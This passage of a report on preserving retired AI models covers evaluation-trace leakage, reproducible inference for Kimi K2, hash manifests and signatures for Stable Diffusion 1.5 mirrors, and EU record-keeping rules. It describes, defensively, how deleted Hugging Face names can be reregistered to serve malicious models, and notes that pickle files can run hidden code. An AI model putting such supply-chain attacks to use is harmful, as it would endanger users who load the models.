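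For traces whose only publication risk is revealing the answers, OpenAI recommends password protection and canary strings. A canary string is a unique piece of text that developers can search for to exclude documents from training data. It works only if developers search for it and everyone who copies the trace includes the string. METR could also publish full traces for the 34 tasks that are already public. These would be useful examples, but Opus 4.6's results suggest that they may not be typical of the whole set.

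Leaked answers no longer matter once a test is retired, so an archive could withhold the traces until then and release them after checking them for hazardous content and personal data.

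## Making stored weights run correctly, from particle physics to Kimi K2

An inspector has to run a model to see how it answers a question that its evaluation traces do not cover, but a weights file can load without an error and still give wrong answers. Particle physicists encountered this problem early because they often need to rerun one another's models years after publication.

### Rerunning searches at the Large Hadron Collider

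Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) search the debris of particle collisions for signs of new particles. Many searches use a trained model to pick out promising collisions. If a theorist later proposes a different particle, other physicists need the old model to work out whether the search would have found it. *Les Houches guide to reusable ML models in LHC analyses* (Araz, Buckley and colleagues, 2023) advises the experiments on how to publish models for this kind of reuse.

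Physicists train most of these models in Python, whose standard format for saving objects is pickle. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding an object in memory. Araz and colleagues consider it unsuitable for long storage because it is specific to Python, is sensitive to version changes, and depends on particular versions of other packages. Opening a pickle file can also run any code hidden in it, so an archivist should not open one from an unknown source. Rotterdam's *finale_model.rds* is also tied to one language, since it is in R's own format.

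Makers of open-weight language models now mostly use a format called safetensors, which holds only arrays of numbers and a short text header with their names and sizes. A programmer could write a reader for it from a one-page description. But the file contains no instructions for using the numbers to run the model.

An Open Neural Network Exchange (ONNX) file holds the weights together with a graph of the operations that use them, such as multiplying the inputs by one array and adding another. Any program that implements the standard operations can run the model without the software used to train it. Araz and colleagues think ONNX has the strongest case as the main format for preserving neural networks in physics, because it has the most support from industry and institutions.

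They are less sure about the long term. Companies developed ONNX to move models between current systems, and nobody can guarantee that a file from 2023 will give identical results in 2050. When they wrote, ONNX could not store some newer kinds of model. They expect archives to need to re-export their files from time to time and test each new version against the old one.

A model that runs is also useless if nobody knows what inputs it needs. ATLAS, one of the LHC experiments, published ONNX networks for one search, but one of the networks' inputs was a score from another, unpublished model. When outside groups tried to reproduce the search, the networks' scores differed significantly from those ATLAS had reported. For another search, ATLAS published the weights and code but no description of the inputs. Araz and colleagues therefore ask for the exact order, units and scaling of every input,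 and for a file of sample inputs with the outputs they should produce.

### What petrifyML converts, and what its makers tested

Many older physics models exist only in formats that few people can still use. *Enabling stable preservation of ML algorithms in high-energy physics with petrifyML* (Buckley, Corpe and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that converts these models to ONNX or to plain code.

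Plain code suits decision trees, because each tree is a set of yes-or-no tests like those in Rotterdam's model. petrifyML writes the tests out as "if" statements in C++ or Python. The result needs no machine-learning library, and a reader can follow it line by line. But the code gets very long for large forests. One ATLAS search used forests of 125,000 trees with at least 120 nodes each, which would take over 30 million lines of C++. petrifyML converts forests like these to ONNX instead.

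Buckley and colleagues tested the conversion on 1,221 models, 1,176 of them neural networks from one physics toolkit. Only 31 models were of a kind that petrifyML turns into plain code, and those versions gave exactly the same outputs as the originals. The ONNX versions differed from the originals by less than one part in a million.

They did not compare outputs for nine models in an ATLAS format called MVAUtils, because the software for running the originals depends so heavily on other ATLAS software that it is nearly impossible to use alone. These nine include the largest models they converted, the forests of 125,000 trees. petrifyML can write a script for the comparison, but someone with access to the ATLAS software has to run it before that software stops working.

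They also found that ONNX can fail much sooner than the 27 years Araz and colleagues worried about. With its default settings and ONNX 1.18, petrifyML produced files that ONNX Runtime 1.22.0, the usual program for running them, could not load. For a while, these were the latest releases of ONNX and ONNX Runtime. Users can avoid the problem by choosing an older version of the format, but an archivist would have to try loading the files to discover it.

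### Kimi K2 at different hosts

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released the weights of its language model Kimi K2 in July 2025. Other companies then sold access to the model on their own computers. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) reports that the same weights performed inconsistently from one host to another and that customers had no easy way to check this.

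Moonshot focused on tool calls. To call a tool, the model writes a request in a fixed format, such as the name of a search program and the words to search for, and the surrounding software carries it out. A small formatting error can make the call fail.

The company's test sends 4,000 fixed requests to a host and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own service. It checks whether each call has a valid format and whether the model calls tools on the same occasions. For the second check, let P be the share of the host's tool calls that Moonshot's service also made, and R the share of Moonshot's calls that the host also made. The similarity score is then

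F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

which is 1 if the two always agree on when to call a tool. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes an adaptation of the test that comes with Moonshot's own results, so people could still use it if Moonshot withdrew its service.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows how badly the same weights can perform. vLLM is an open-source program for serving language models, and an engineer used it to run the September 2025 version of K2 through Moonshot's test.

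| Setup | Tool calls attempted | Valid tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's service | 1,286 | 1,286 |
| Moonshot's "Turbo" service | 1,301 | 1,301 |
| vLLM before repairs | 248 | 218 |
| vLLM after repairs | 1,325 | 1,007 |

The post's text gives 971 valid calls after the repairs, but its table gives 1,007. The F1 score after the repairs was about 0.84, even though nearly a quarter of the calls were invalid. F1 measures only whether the model calls a tool at the right times, so an archive needs a separate limit for invalid calls.

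Moonshot later replaced this test with a broader one. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, published with the model K2.6, describes six checks. One confirms the host enforces the right settings. The others test tool calls, reading text in images, understanding images, long mathematical solutions and programming, though Moonshot has not released the programming test. The full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight accelerators each. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so they can find faults before customers do, and promises to publish a table of results.

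Moonshot competes with the hosts it grades, so customers have some reason to be wary of its rankings, though hosts can run the published tests themselves. The bigger difficulty for an archive is that the official service has functions that the weights don't include, as the repairs to vLLM showed.

### Templates, tokenizers and other software around K2

Most of the failures on vLLM came from the chat template. At the end of a prompt, the template should add a marker that opens the model's turn. vLLM left it out, so K2 continued the text instead of answering. The engineer found the fault by building the prompt separately and sending it to a simpler part of vLLM that accepts finished text, which made most of the failures disappear.

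vLLM dropped the option for this marker, though neither program was obviously broken. For security, vLLM passed a template only the options that the tokenizer's code listed by name, and K2's tokenizer accepted this option without listing it. A second fault appeared only in conversations with earlier tool calls and an empty message. vLLM converted the empty message into a list, and the template wrote the list's programming notation into the prompt.

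Moonshot fixed these faults by changing the template and the tokenizer's configuration file. The weights stayed the same, so anyone who had saved K2 before the change would have the right weights but a configuration that failed on that version of vLLM. An archive should keep both configurations, with their dates, because an inspector may want to know how K2 performed at a particular host before the repair.

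Two other pieces of software helped Moonshot's own service. One relabeled earlier tool calls to match the format K2 expected. Without it, K2 sometimes copied an unfamiliar label, and vLLM rejected the call. The other, called the Enforcer, prevented K2 from calling a tool that the current request did not offer. vLLM had no equivalent, and K2 sometimes called an image generator that appeared only earlier in the conversation. The vLLM project attributes the invalid calls that remained after the repairs to this problem. The perfect score in the first row of the table therefore reflects both K2 and the Enforcer, and someone who revived only the weights should not expect to match it.

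### Reduced precision and sampling settings

Hosts can save memory by storing each weight in fewer bits, which is called quantization. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, so each weight is rounded to the nearest one. If the values are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.34 becomes 0.3. These rounding errors may not show in a short answer, so Moonshot uses long mathematical solutions to look for them.

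A model's original weights may use fewer bits than later copies. Moonshot released a later model, K2 Thinking, in a 4-bit format, as Willison (2025) notes in *Kimi K2 Thinking*. The weights of Kimi K3, released in July 2026, are a 1.56 TB download for 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Willison (2026), which works out to about 4.5 bits per parameter. Converting such a file to 16 bits would make it several times larger without recovering any detail. The archive should keep the weights as the maker released them and any quantized version that a host used.

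Moonshot traced a significant share of the strange test scores for K2 Thinking to wrong sampling settings. Its service now requires a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 when the model reasons before answering. Top-p limits the choice of the next token to the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least that value. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.07 and 0.03, a top-p of 0.95 keeps the first three, while a top-p of 0.90 keeps only the first two. A host that used 0.90 could therefore never produce some answers that the official service could.

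### The order of additions

Even a host that gets all of this right may not reproduce an answer exactly, because of the rounding that also makes training runs diverge. An ordinary computer working in double precision, the usual format for scientific calculations, gives

(10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 = 1

10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 1) = 0

Double-precision numbers near 10²⁰ are 16,384 apart, so adding 1 to −10²⁰ has no effect. In the second line, the 1 is lost before the large numbers cancel. Language models usually calculate at much lower precision. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, 256 + 1 gives 256.

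Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, investigates why a model can give different answers to the same prompt. The researchers gave the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. They set the temperature to 0, which makes the program always pick the most probable token, and still got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

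Such differences came from the number of other requests the server was handling. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and its software chooses the fastest way to divide up the additions for a batch of that size. The batch grows and shrinks with demand, so the wording of an answer can depend on how busy the service is. People often attribute the differences to the unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish, but when the researchers repeated one large multiplication on a graphics processor, they got the same result every time.

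The researchers then replaced the relevant kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on an accelerator, with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 answers were now identical. The change made the service slower, and in a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. The method also does not guarantee the same answers if the accelerator or software version changes.

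### Follow-up work in 2026

Several groups have since tried to get repeatable answers with less overhead. *CoRun* (2026) relies on scheduling instead of special kernels. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) keep the batch size and the layout of the protected request fixed while the other requests change. In their tests, this method was more than twice as fast as vLLM's own repeatable mode.

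They also found that changing the layout of the batch changed two tool calls in 188 test requests. Even one changed call can make an agent take a different action. *Vosti* (2026) adds that stable kernels are not enough if the serving software passes them different inputs, for instance from its store of earlier calculations.

An archive does not have to serve thousands of people, so it can avoid the changing batches by running one question at a time, but the answers may still vary. Qi and colleagues ran a single prompt by itself several times on an Nvidia H100 accelerator and got different answers until they turned off one of its standard routines. At one step, a token's score had changed from 24.625 to 24.5, which put another token ahead of it.

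*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that identical results also require the same accelerator model, software, quantization format, kernels and division of work among accelerators. With these fixed, the researchers got identical results even when they swapped one card for another of the same model. Results still varied for a few models with integer-quantized weights, because some of their kernels added numbers in whatever order the processors finished. Thinking Machines Lab rejected this explanation for ordinary models, but it is correct for some quantized ones.

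Getting the same answer on different accelerators is harder. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents kernels whose results match bit for bit on three generations of Nvidia hardware. The kernels cover only a model's linear layers, which do most of its multiplication. This is encouraging for archives, but a machine from 2050 will differ from these three generations far more than they differ from one another.

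### A minimal runtime

An archive should store at least four things for running a model, besides the files in the frozen copy.

The most durable is a reference implementation, a program that performs each of the model's calculations in a clear order, with comments and no tricks for speed. It serves the same purpose as petrifyML's plain code, except that the weights stay in their own file. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), a comparison of five programs for running language models, uses Hugging Face's Transformers library as its reference. That library is a good starting point, but it supports many models, so the archivist should extract the code for the one in the archive. The code for K2 must include the rule for choosing which parts of the model process each token.

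The archive also needs the fast software that people used, with the exact version of every library. It should hold the packages themselves, not just a list of version numbers, because a download site may delete a version. It can store them in a container, which bundles the program with its libraries and most of the operating system's files. Anyone with a compatible machine can then start the program without installing each part.

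A container relies on the host machine for the accelerator and the core of the operating system, and normally for the accelerator's driver too. A container from 2026 may start in 2050 and fail as soon as it tries to use an Nvidia H100. The archive should keep a copy of the driver and record the model of accelerator, how many there were and how they shared the work. A few spare accelerators would help for some years, but they would eventually wear out.

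This is why the runtime needs to be able to run on only an ordinary processor (CPU). CPUs are simpler to replace, and if today's kind disappears, someone can probably emulate it, as David Pitts did for the IBM 7094 that ran ELIZA. Running K2 this way would be slow because it uses about 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token. If plain code did one billion multiplications a second, each token would take about 32 seconds and a 100-token answer nearly an hour, not counting the time to read the prompt. That is too slow for a chat but acceptable for checking a faster runtime. An optimised CPU program could be much quicker.

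The last part is a set of reference outputs, with a tolerance for how far a revived model's outputs may differ from them. The CPU path should not be required to match them exactly. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, points out that PyTorch's developers do not generally guarantee bit-identical training on CPUs and graphics processors, and the same rounding affects a model's answers.

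### An acceptance test

The archivist should prepare the test while the original system still works and run it on every later runtime.

| Check | Method | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Convert saved conversations to token numbers | Every number matches |
| Scores | Feed in the recorded answer one token at a time and compare the model's scores for the next token | Differences within the stated tolerance |
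| Repetition | Run the same prompts alone several times on one machine at temperature 0 | Identical answers |
| Behaviour | Collect many answers with the original sampling settings | Rates differ by no more than chance would explain |

The first check would have caught both template faults in K2 before anyone looked at an answer, if the saved conversations had included one with an earlier tool call and an empty message. It also needs very little computing because it does not use the weights.

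In the second check, the program must continue from the recorded token even where the revived model would have chosen a different one. Otherwise a near-tie between two tokens could change the rest of the answer, and the two sets of scores would no longer refer to the same text. This method is called teacher forcing, and *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* uses it for its own comparisons.

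The tolerance should come from measurement. Before the model is retired, the archivist can run it on two or three kinds of accelerator and on the CPU path, note the largest difference in scores and set the limit slightly above it. A guessed limit could easily be too strict. The two scores in Qi and colleagues' example, 24.5 and 24.625, are neighbouring values in bfloat16, so a limit of 0.1 would have rejected the correct model on the same machine. A limit that is too loose may let a quantized copy through. The archivist can check for this by confirming that a deliberately quantized copy fails the test.

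### When an exact repeat is unnecessary

*LLM-42* (2026) argues that many uses of language models neither need nor benefit from bit-for-bit repetition. The same is true of many historical questions. A hosted service that picked tokens at random, in batches that changed with demand, would not have repeated its answers. A historian who wants to know how often it refused medical questions needs a revived model with the same refusal rate, so the relevant check is the fourth.

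A comparison of refusal rates between the original model and the revived one needs enough answers to be useful. If the original refused 30 of 100 requests and the revived model refuses 38 of 100, chance alone would produce a gap of that size fairly often. With 300 and 380 refusals out of 1,000, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, and the archivist should look for a fault. The archivist should also compare the rates separately for different kinds of request, because a model that refuses too many medical questions and too few legal ones could still match the original's overall rate.

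Exact repetition is worthwhile when a dispute is about one answer. If a court asks whether a model could have produced a certain sentence, an expert can feed in the conversation and calculate the probability of each token in the sentence. This requires accurate scores but doesn't require repeating the original random choices. A second expert should be able to get the same figures, so the archive has to keep the machine, software and batch the same. Even then, a match would show only that the model could have written the sentence, and proving that it did would require the service's logs.

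## Hashes, signatures and custody logs after Stable Diffusion 1.5 was removed

An acceptance test shows whether a model runs as it should, but the archivist must also know that its weights are the ones the maker released. Users of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 model that makes images from written descriptions, had to check this for themselves after the New York company Runway deleted its public copy on 29 August 2024.

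### Why Runway removed the model

The makers of Stable Diffusion trained it on images from LAION, a huge index of web links and captions. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the index contained links to sexual images of children, and LAION withdrew it. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, LAION announced a cleaned-up index, with more than 2,000 links removed, the day after Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, praised the improvement but wanted distributors to withdraw the "tainted models" that could still produce such images. Version 1.5 was an obvious candidate for withdrawal because Stanford had called it the most popular model for generating explicit imagery.

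Runway described the removal as a "planned deprecation" of research models and code that it had not actively maintained. But David Evan Harris, a researcher at Berkeley, had asked the company about the model only days before. The reason matters to an archive because someone has to save a copy of a neglected model, while a model withdrawn for safety may need restricted storage.

### What stopped working

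Runway had published Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Hugging Face, and other people's software relied on that address. dn6, a developer of Hugging Face's image-generation library Diffusers, explained that when a user loaded weights from a single file, the library looked up the configuration in Runway's repository. After the removal, the lookup failed even for people who had the weights on disk, unless they also had a saved copy of the repository. Users could avoid this by naming another repository with a compatible configuration. A July 2024 file list from Hugging Face shows the repository's index file at 541 bytes and the weights at 4.27 GB.

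The missing page confused people long afterwards. In *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, aki0327 mistook the error for a licence agreement problem and asked for access. Another user recommended a copy "with the same content".

That copy belongs to a community account, Hugging Face's *SD v1.5*, with only one listed member. In November 2025 its page showed 2.36 million beside the model, apparently a count of recent downloads. One user on Hugging Face's staff, hysts, changed an application to load the model from there instead of from one person's copy. The model card of another mirror, which flishh re-posted as *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, warns that the mirror is not affiliated with Runway. Anyone who downloads from such an account needs some other reason to believe that the file is the original.

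### Comparing hashes

The usual hash is SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into 64 hexadecimal digits. For *v1-5 / v1-5-pruned-emaonly.safetensors*, which patrickvonplaten labelled a duplicate from Runway's repository, the hash begins 6ce01616. All 64 digits are the same for a 2026 copy of *v1-5-pruned-emaonly.safetensors* from slot-sloop and for wyyadd's *sd-1.5 / v1-5-pruned-emaonly.safetensors*, which is a copy of another copy. A user whose download has this hash has the same file as all three, because an accidental match is unlikely enough to ignore and nobody knows a practical way to build a different file with the same SHA-256.

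The three copies could match and all be wrong if they descend from one bad copy. The patrickvonplaten copy is the best evidence of the three because it is labelled as coming directly from Runway's repository. A dated capture of Runway's own page for the file would be better because nobody would have to trust a label.

In February 2025, Runway's emptied Hugging Face account still carried a note saying that the company no longer maintained it. Runway could have listed the hashes of the deleted files in that note, which would have let people check surviving copies without Runway making the model available again.

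A claim that two files match does not replace computing their hashes. Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, an archival copy, describes its main file as "hash-identical" to Runway's. An account named ZXC172 repeats this description word for word, including the links to Comfy-Org's files, so the text on that account's page describes Comfy-Org's upload.

Any change to a file also changes its hash. Comfy-Org offers a second, 16-bit version of the weights, which needs less memory but has a different hash. Runway's repository held these weights as both a pickle file and a safetensors file, which also have different hashes. To connect such versions, an archivist has to record the conversion method and compare the numbers inside the files.

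### A manifest for the whole archive

The slot-sloop repository contains only one file because its owner wanted to avoid downloading gigabytes of variants. That suits its purpose, but an archive also needs the Safety Checker, a separate component that screens finished images, because the model's makers intended people to use the two together. Someone could verify the weights by their hash and still run the system without its filter.

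A manifest guards against this. As Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains, it records each file's path along with its hash, so an inspector can spot a missing or extra file as well as a changed one. The manifest's own hash covers the whole archive, because a change to any listed file changes that file's entry and therefore the manifest's hash.

### Finding a damaged file with a hash tree

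If the overall hash doesn't match, the inspector will want to know which part of the archive changed. A hash tree, or Merkle tree, makes this quick. The archivist hashes each file, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, remains. For four weight files W₁ to W₄, with H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two values end to end:

h₁ = H(W₁), h₂ = H(W₂), h₃ = H(W₃), h₄ = H(W₄)

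h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)

root = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

Suppose a disk error changes one bit of W₃. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Hash | Recorded at deposit | Computed now | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | a90c | 62e7 | No |
| h₁₂ | e402 | e402 | Yes |
| h₃₄ | 7b36 | 1fd8 | No |
| h₃ | c77e | 08b5 | No |
| h₄ | 5d19 | 5d19 | Yes |

The roots differ, so the inspector compares the hashes one level down. The match at h₁₂ shows that W₁ and W₂ are intact. The mismatch is at h₃₄, so the inspector checks the file hashes below it and finds that the archive has to replace only W₃.

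For four files, a plain list of hashes would work just as well. A tree helps when there are many pieces, for instance when the archivist has split a huge file into small blocks so that a repair doesn't require copying all of it. The tree also lets someone check one piece without the rest. To check W₃ alone, an inspector needs that file, h₄, h₁₂ and a trusted root. With 1,048,576 pieces, the same check takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes, while the full list would be about 34 MB.

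### Signing the manifest

Someone who replaces the files can also write a new manifest for them. A digital signature prevents a stranger from passing that manifest off as the maker's. The maker computes the signature from the manifest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The check fails if the manifest has changed since it was signed.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a common format for signing models in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate signature file that lists every file in the bundle with its hash and has one signature over the whole list. The bundle can include the configuration, tokenizer and datasets as well as the weights. Because the signature is separate, an archivist can add one without altering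 or repackaging the model.

Signers can use an organisation's certificates, a bare key pair or Sigstore, a service that links a signature to an existing account such as an email address. Sigstore users have no long-term private key to protect. The package description for *model-signing 1.1.1*, a version of OpenSSF's signing tool, also lists support for keys on hardware devices.

Anyone checking a model's signature has to know whose signature to expect, because an impostor can sign a fake model under their own name. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore takes as input the claimed signer and the service that confirmed that identity.

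Adoption has begun but looks cautious. OpenSSF announced version 1.0 of the tool before the format had its formal specification. Contributors to the project come from Google, NVIDIA, Meta, Microsoft and other companies. IBM signs its Granite models and tells users which email address to look for. In an April 2026 copy of *Signature verification*, IBM still called the feature experimental and warned that updates might break it. The instructions also give the tool's version as 1.0.1 in the text and 1.1.1 in the command. An archive should keep each signature together with the exact program that checks it.

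It is unclear whose signature would have identified the official version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Runway and Stability AI were both involved with the model, and if each had signed a different file as the official version, both signatures would have been valid. Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take down Runway's release as a leak of Stability AI's intellectual property, then withdrew the request. *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face's public thread about the dispute, shows that Hugging Face did not know what the two companies had agreed.

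### Recording the date in a public log

A signer can set a computer's clock to any date, so a date inside a signature proves little. Sigstore deals with this by recording signatures in a public log. It can add new entries but cannot change old ones unnoticed. The log is a hash tree, and its operator publishes the root as the log grows. Outsiders who kept an earlier root can check that the new tree still contains everything in the old one.

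A log entry from 2027 shows that the signed manifest existed by then. If a thief steals the signing key in 2035, people can still trust the earlier signature and reject any the thief makes. But the log cannot establish anything about the time before the entry. If Runway signed a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 now, the entry would come more than two years after the removal, and people would have to take Runway's word that the copy had not changed in between.

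### A familiar name is not proof

Many programs identify a model only by its Hugging Face address, which combines an account name with a model name. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, a report for the security company Palo Alto Networks, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) found that other people could register the names of deleted accounts. A program that still used the old address could then fetch a different model, possibly one containing harmful code. This could happen even after the original owner had moved the model to a new account, and users might not notice because their software kept working.

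Saraf and Balassiano found addresses at risk in Google's and Microsoft's model catalogues and in thousands of open-source projects. Google now checks daily for models whose owners have disappeared and stops customers from deploying them. They advise developers to request an exact commit, which is a fixed state of a repository, keep copies they have checked, and search their code for addresses that no longer have owners. A commit's identifier is a hash that depends on the contents, so a new owner can't offer different files under the same identifier.

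Runway's decision to keep its empty account was useful, whatever the motive, because nobody else can take the name while the account exists. Other companies that withdraw models should keep their accounts too.

### A specimen custody log

The custody log below is for an imaginary model. The archive keeps three copies and promises to check them every March.

| Date | People | Event | Manifest hash |
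|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2027 | Maker's engineer, archivist A | Deposit of 14 files on an encrypted drive; maker's signature valid | 7c1e |
| 3 March 2028 | Archivist A | Integrity check of all three copies | 7c1e, matches |
| 10 June 2028 | Archivist B | Format migration from pickle to safetensors; converter and version named; reference outputs match; originals kept | 7c1e for originals, d208 for converted files |
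| 2 February 2029 | Visiting researcher, archivist B | Access: 400 prompts on the archive's computer; no weights taken away | Both match |
| 15 September 2031 | Archivist A, second archive | Transfer of all copies; receiver computed the hashes on arrival | Both match |

The log has no entries for more than two and a half years before the transfer, so the archive missed three of its March checks or failed to record them. Since both hashes matched in September 2031, the inspector can be confident that the files were intact when they arrived. But anyone with access during the gap could have copied the weights or run the model without changing either hash. If the hashes had not matched, the inspector would know only that the files had changed after 2 February 2029, and would have trouble telling decay from tampering.

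A less visible gap may come before the custody log's first entry. Suppose the maker withdrew the model on 3 January 2027 and nobody recorded a hash while it was in service. A later match can then show only that the files haven't changed since the deposit in March. For the two months before that, the archive has only the maker's word that they stayed the same.

Staff could also delete an embarrassing entry from the log. To make this detectable, each entry can include the hash of the one before it, so that removing an entry breaks the chain. Someone in full control of the log could recalculate the whole chain, so the archive should regularly post the latest hash in a public log. Even then, nobody can detect a visit that staff never recorded.

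Among the Stable Diffusion mirrors, slot-sloop's short card comes closest to a proper deposit entry. It gives the source repository, the exact commit, the hash and the command for checking it, and states that the file is unmodified. It does not trace the community copy back to Runway.

### Records in two 2026 projects

Small teams can keep records like these. In *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems*, Gatere (2026) describes speech-recognition models for Kikuyu, Dholuo and Kalenjin, with checksums for the files, an artifact manifest and private mirrors of the checkpoints. The weights, configuration and tokenizer are in one archive file, so a single hash covers all three. Gatere also reports that the models started from another developer's Kenyan Swahili model, which came from one of NVIDIA's. An archive of the Kikuyu model should record the hashes of both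 earlier models.

*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute on adapting DeepSeek's models to planning and scheduling problems, has an appendix on linking each training stage to the deployed model and its test results. The appendix covers confidence levels and registering older work after the fact. Both are useful in an archive because a link someone reconstructs from memory deserves less trust than one a program recorded during training.

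### Whether the signer told the truth about training

A signature can be valid even when the statement it signs is false. According to the model card for Stable Diffusion 1.5, its makers started with the weights of version 1.2 and trained them for 595,000 steps on a subset of LAION, with 2,048 images in each step. That is about 1.2 billion images, counting repeats. The correct weights file and a valid signature from the makers would not be enough to confirm any of these numbers.

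Gatere disclosed in his report that the data for choosing among the Kalenjin checkpoints included examples from the test set, which makes the resulting score less reliable. No hash would have exposed this, because the files would have passed the same checks whether or not he disclosed it.

OpenSSF plans to add training-data sources, hardware and other details to the signed record. This would make it easier to trace false claims to whoever signed them, but it would not show which claims are false.

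*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to check a developer's claims about a model's training data. The developer gives a verifier the data, code and checkpoints, and the verifier can rerun selected stretches of training. The verifier can also look for signs that the model saw the stated data when the developer says it did, since a model usually predicts an example better just after training on it. If the examples for a given stretch show no such improvement, the developer may have substituted other data. A small secret addition to the data is much harder to catch than a large substitution.

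Rounding differences make even a partial rerun of training diverge from the original. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) had the developer record certain rounding decisions, so that a verifier with a different kind of graphics processor could repeat the training exactly. A hash tree of checkpoints then shows where two runs first differ. They tested this on models no larger than the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2.

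Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) used a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a developer prove that training followed the stated procedure on a fixed dataset without revealing the data. For an image-recognition model with 10 million parameters, producing the proof took about 15 minutes per training step. At that rate, 595,000 steps would take about 17 years, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 is roughly a hundred times larger than that model. The proof ties the weights to the hash of a dataset but doesn't show what the dataset contains. Work from 2026 on reproducing a model's answers bit for bit helps establish which weights produced an answer, but it doesn't trace the weights back to their training data.

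None of these methods would help an outsider much with Stable Diffusion 1.5. A verifier would need the index that LAION withdrew, every image it linked to, the order in which the images were used in training, and checkpoints saved during training. The cleaned-up index could not replace the withdrawn one because it is a different dataset.

### Volunteer mirrors and justified withdrawals

Stable Diffusion 1.5 survived because individuals happened to have copies. LibreAGI, a file-sharing network for open-weight models, tries to make a model's survival less dependent on luck. Alvy (2026), in *LibreAGI, el arca de Noé de los modelos de inteligencia artificial*, reports that members earn credits for sharing models over BitTorrent, which passes files directly between users' computers. Members earn four times the base rate for sharing a model with only one copy left, and the credits also depend on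 the model's size and how long they share it. Two similar projects, LLM Torrents and DrForbin, distribute models such as Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM.

Paying more for scarce models is sensible, since volunteers would otherwise tend to keep those that are already widely available. LibreAGI also checks files against their original sources and publishes a signed catalogue from which others could rebuild the network. These checks must happen while the source is still online. Now that Stable Diffusion 1.5 has been removed, a new member could only compare its hashes with those that earlier copiers recorded. Volunteers can leave at any time, so an archive should treat their copies as extras rather than its main copies.

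The same copying defeats withdrawals made for good reasons. In *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets*, Ananny, Corry and colleagues identify several datasets that kept circulating after their makers deprecated them. Models also keep circulating after they are withdrawn. The site Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people, which users had used to make sexual images without those people's consent. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

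A platform can refuse any file whose hash is on a list of withdrawn models, but this stops only exact copies. An ordinary conversion, such as the 16-bit version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, produces a new hash, and so does any fine-tuning, so hashes are a poor way to recognise models derived from the original.

Comfy-Org has a legitimate need to keep its copy for purposes such as testing old models. But if the 2.36 million on the community page does count downloads, public use goes far beyond that need, and Runway's removal did little to meet Thiel's concern. A few testers and historians do not need a public download. Ananny and colleagues propose a central repository that would archive datasets and track their withdrawal, with a procedure for appeals. A similar repository for models could hold the weights under supervised access and publish the hashes, the date of withdrawal and the reason.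 Volunteer networks could then check whether a scarce model had been withdrawn for a good reason before offering credits for it.

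## What the EU AI Act requires to be kept, and what other law requires to be deleted

Most of the records described so far survived because somebody chose to keep them. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to keep documents about certain systems for ten years. Other laws and court settlements require companies to destroy data, and occasionally whole models.

### High-risk systems and the new dates

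The Act's main record-keeping rules apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets welfare benefits. Annex I covers AI in products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices. Most duties fall on the provider, which is the company or public body that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name.

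The dates below come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the rules in July 2026.

| High-risk system | When the rules apply |
|---|---|
| Use listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Product covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Already on the market by then | Only after a significant change to its design |
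| Already on the market and meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The third row contains a large exception. If a company starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 and never significantly changes the tool's design, it can go on selling new copies to private employers without ever having to keep these records.

### Ten years of documents

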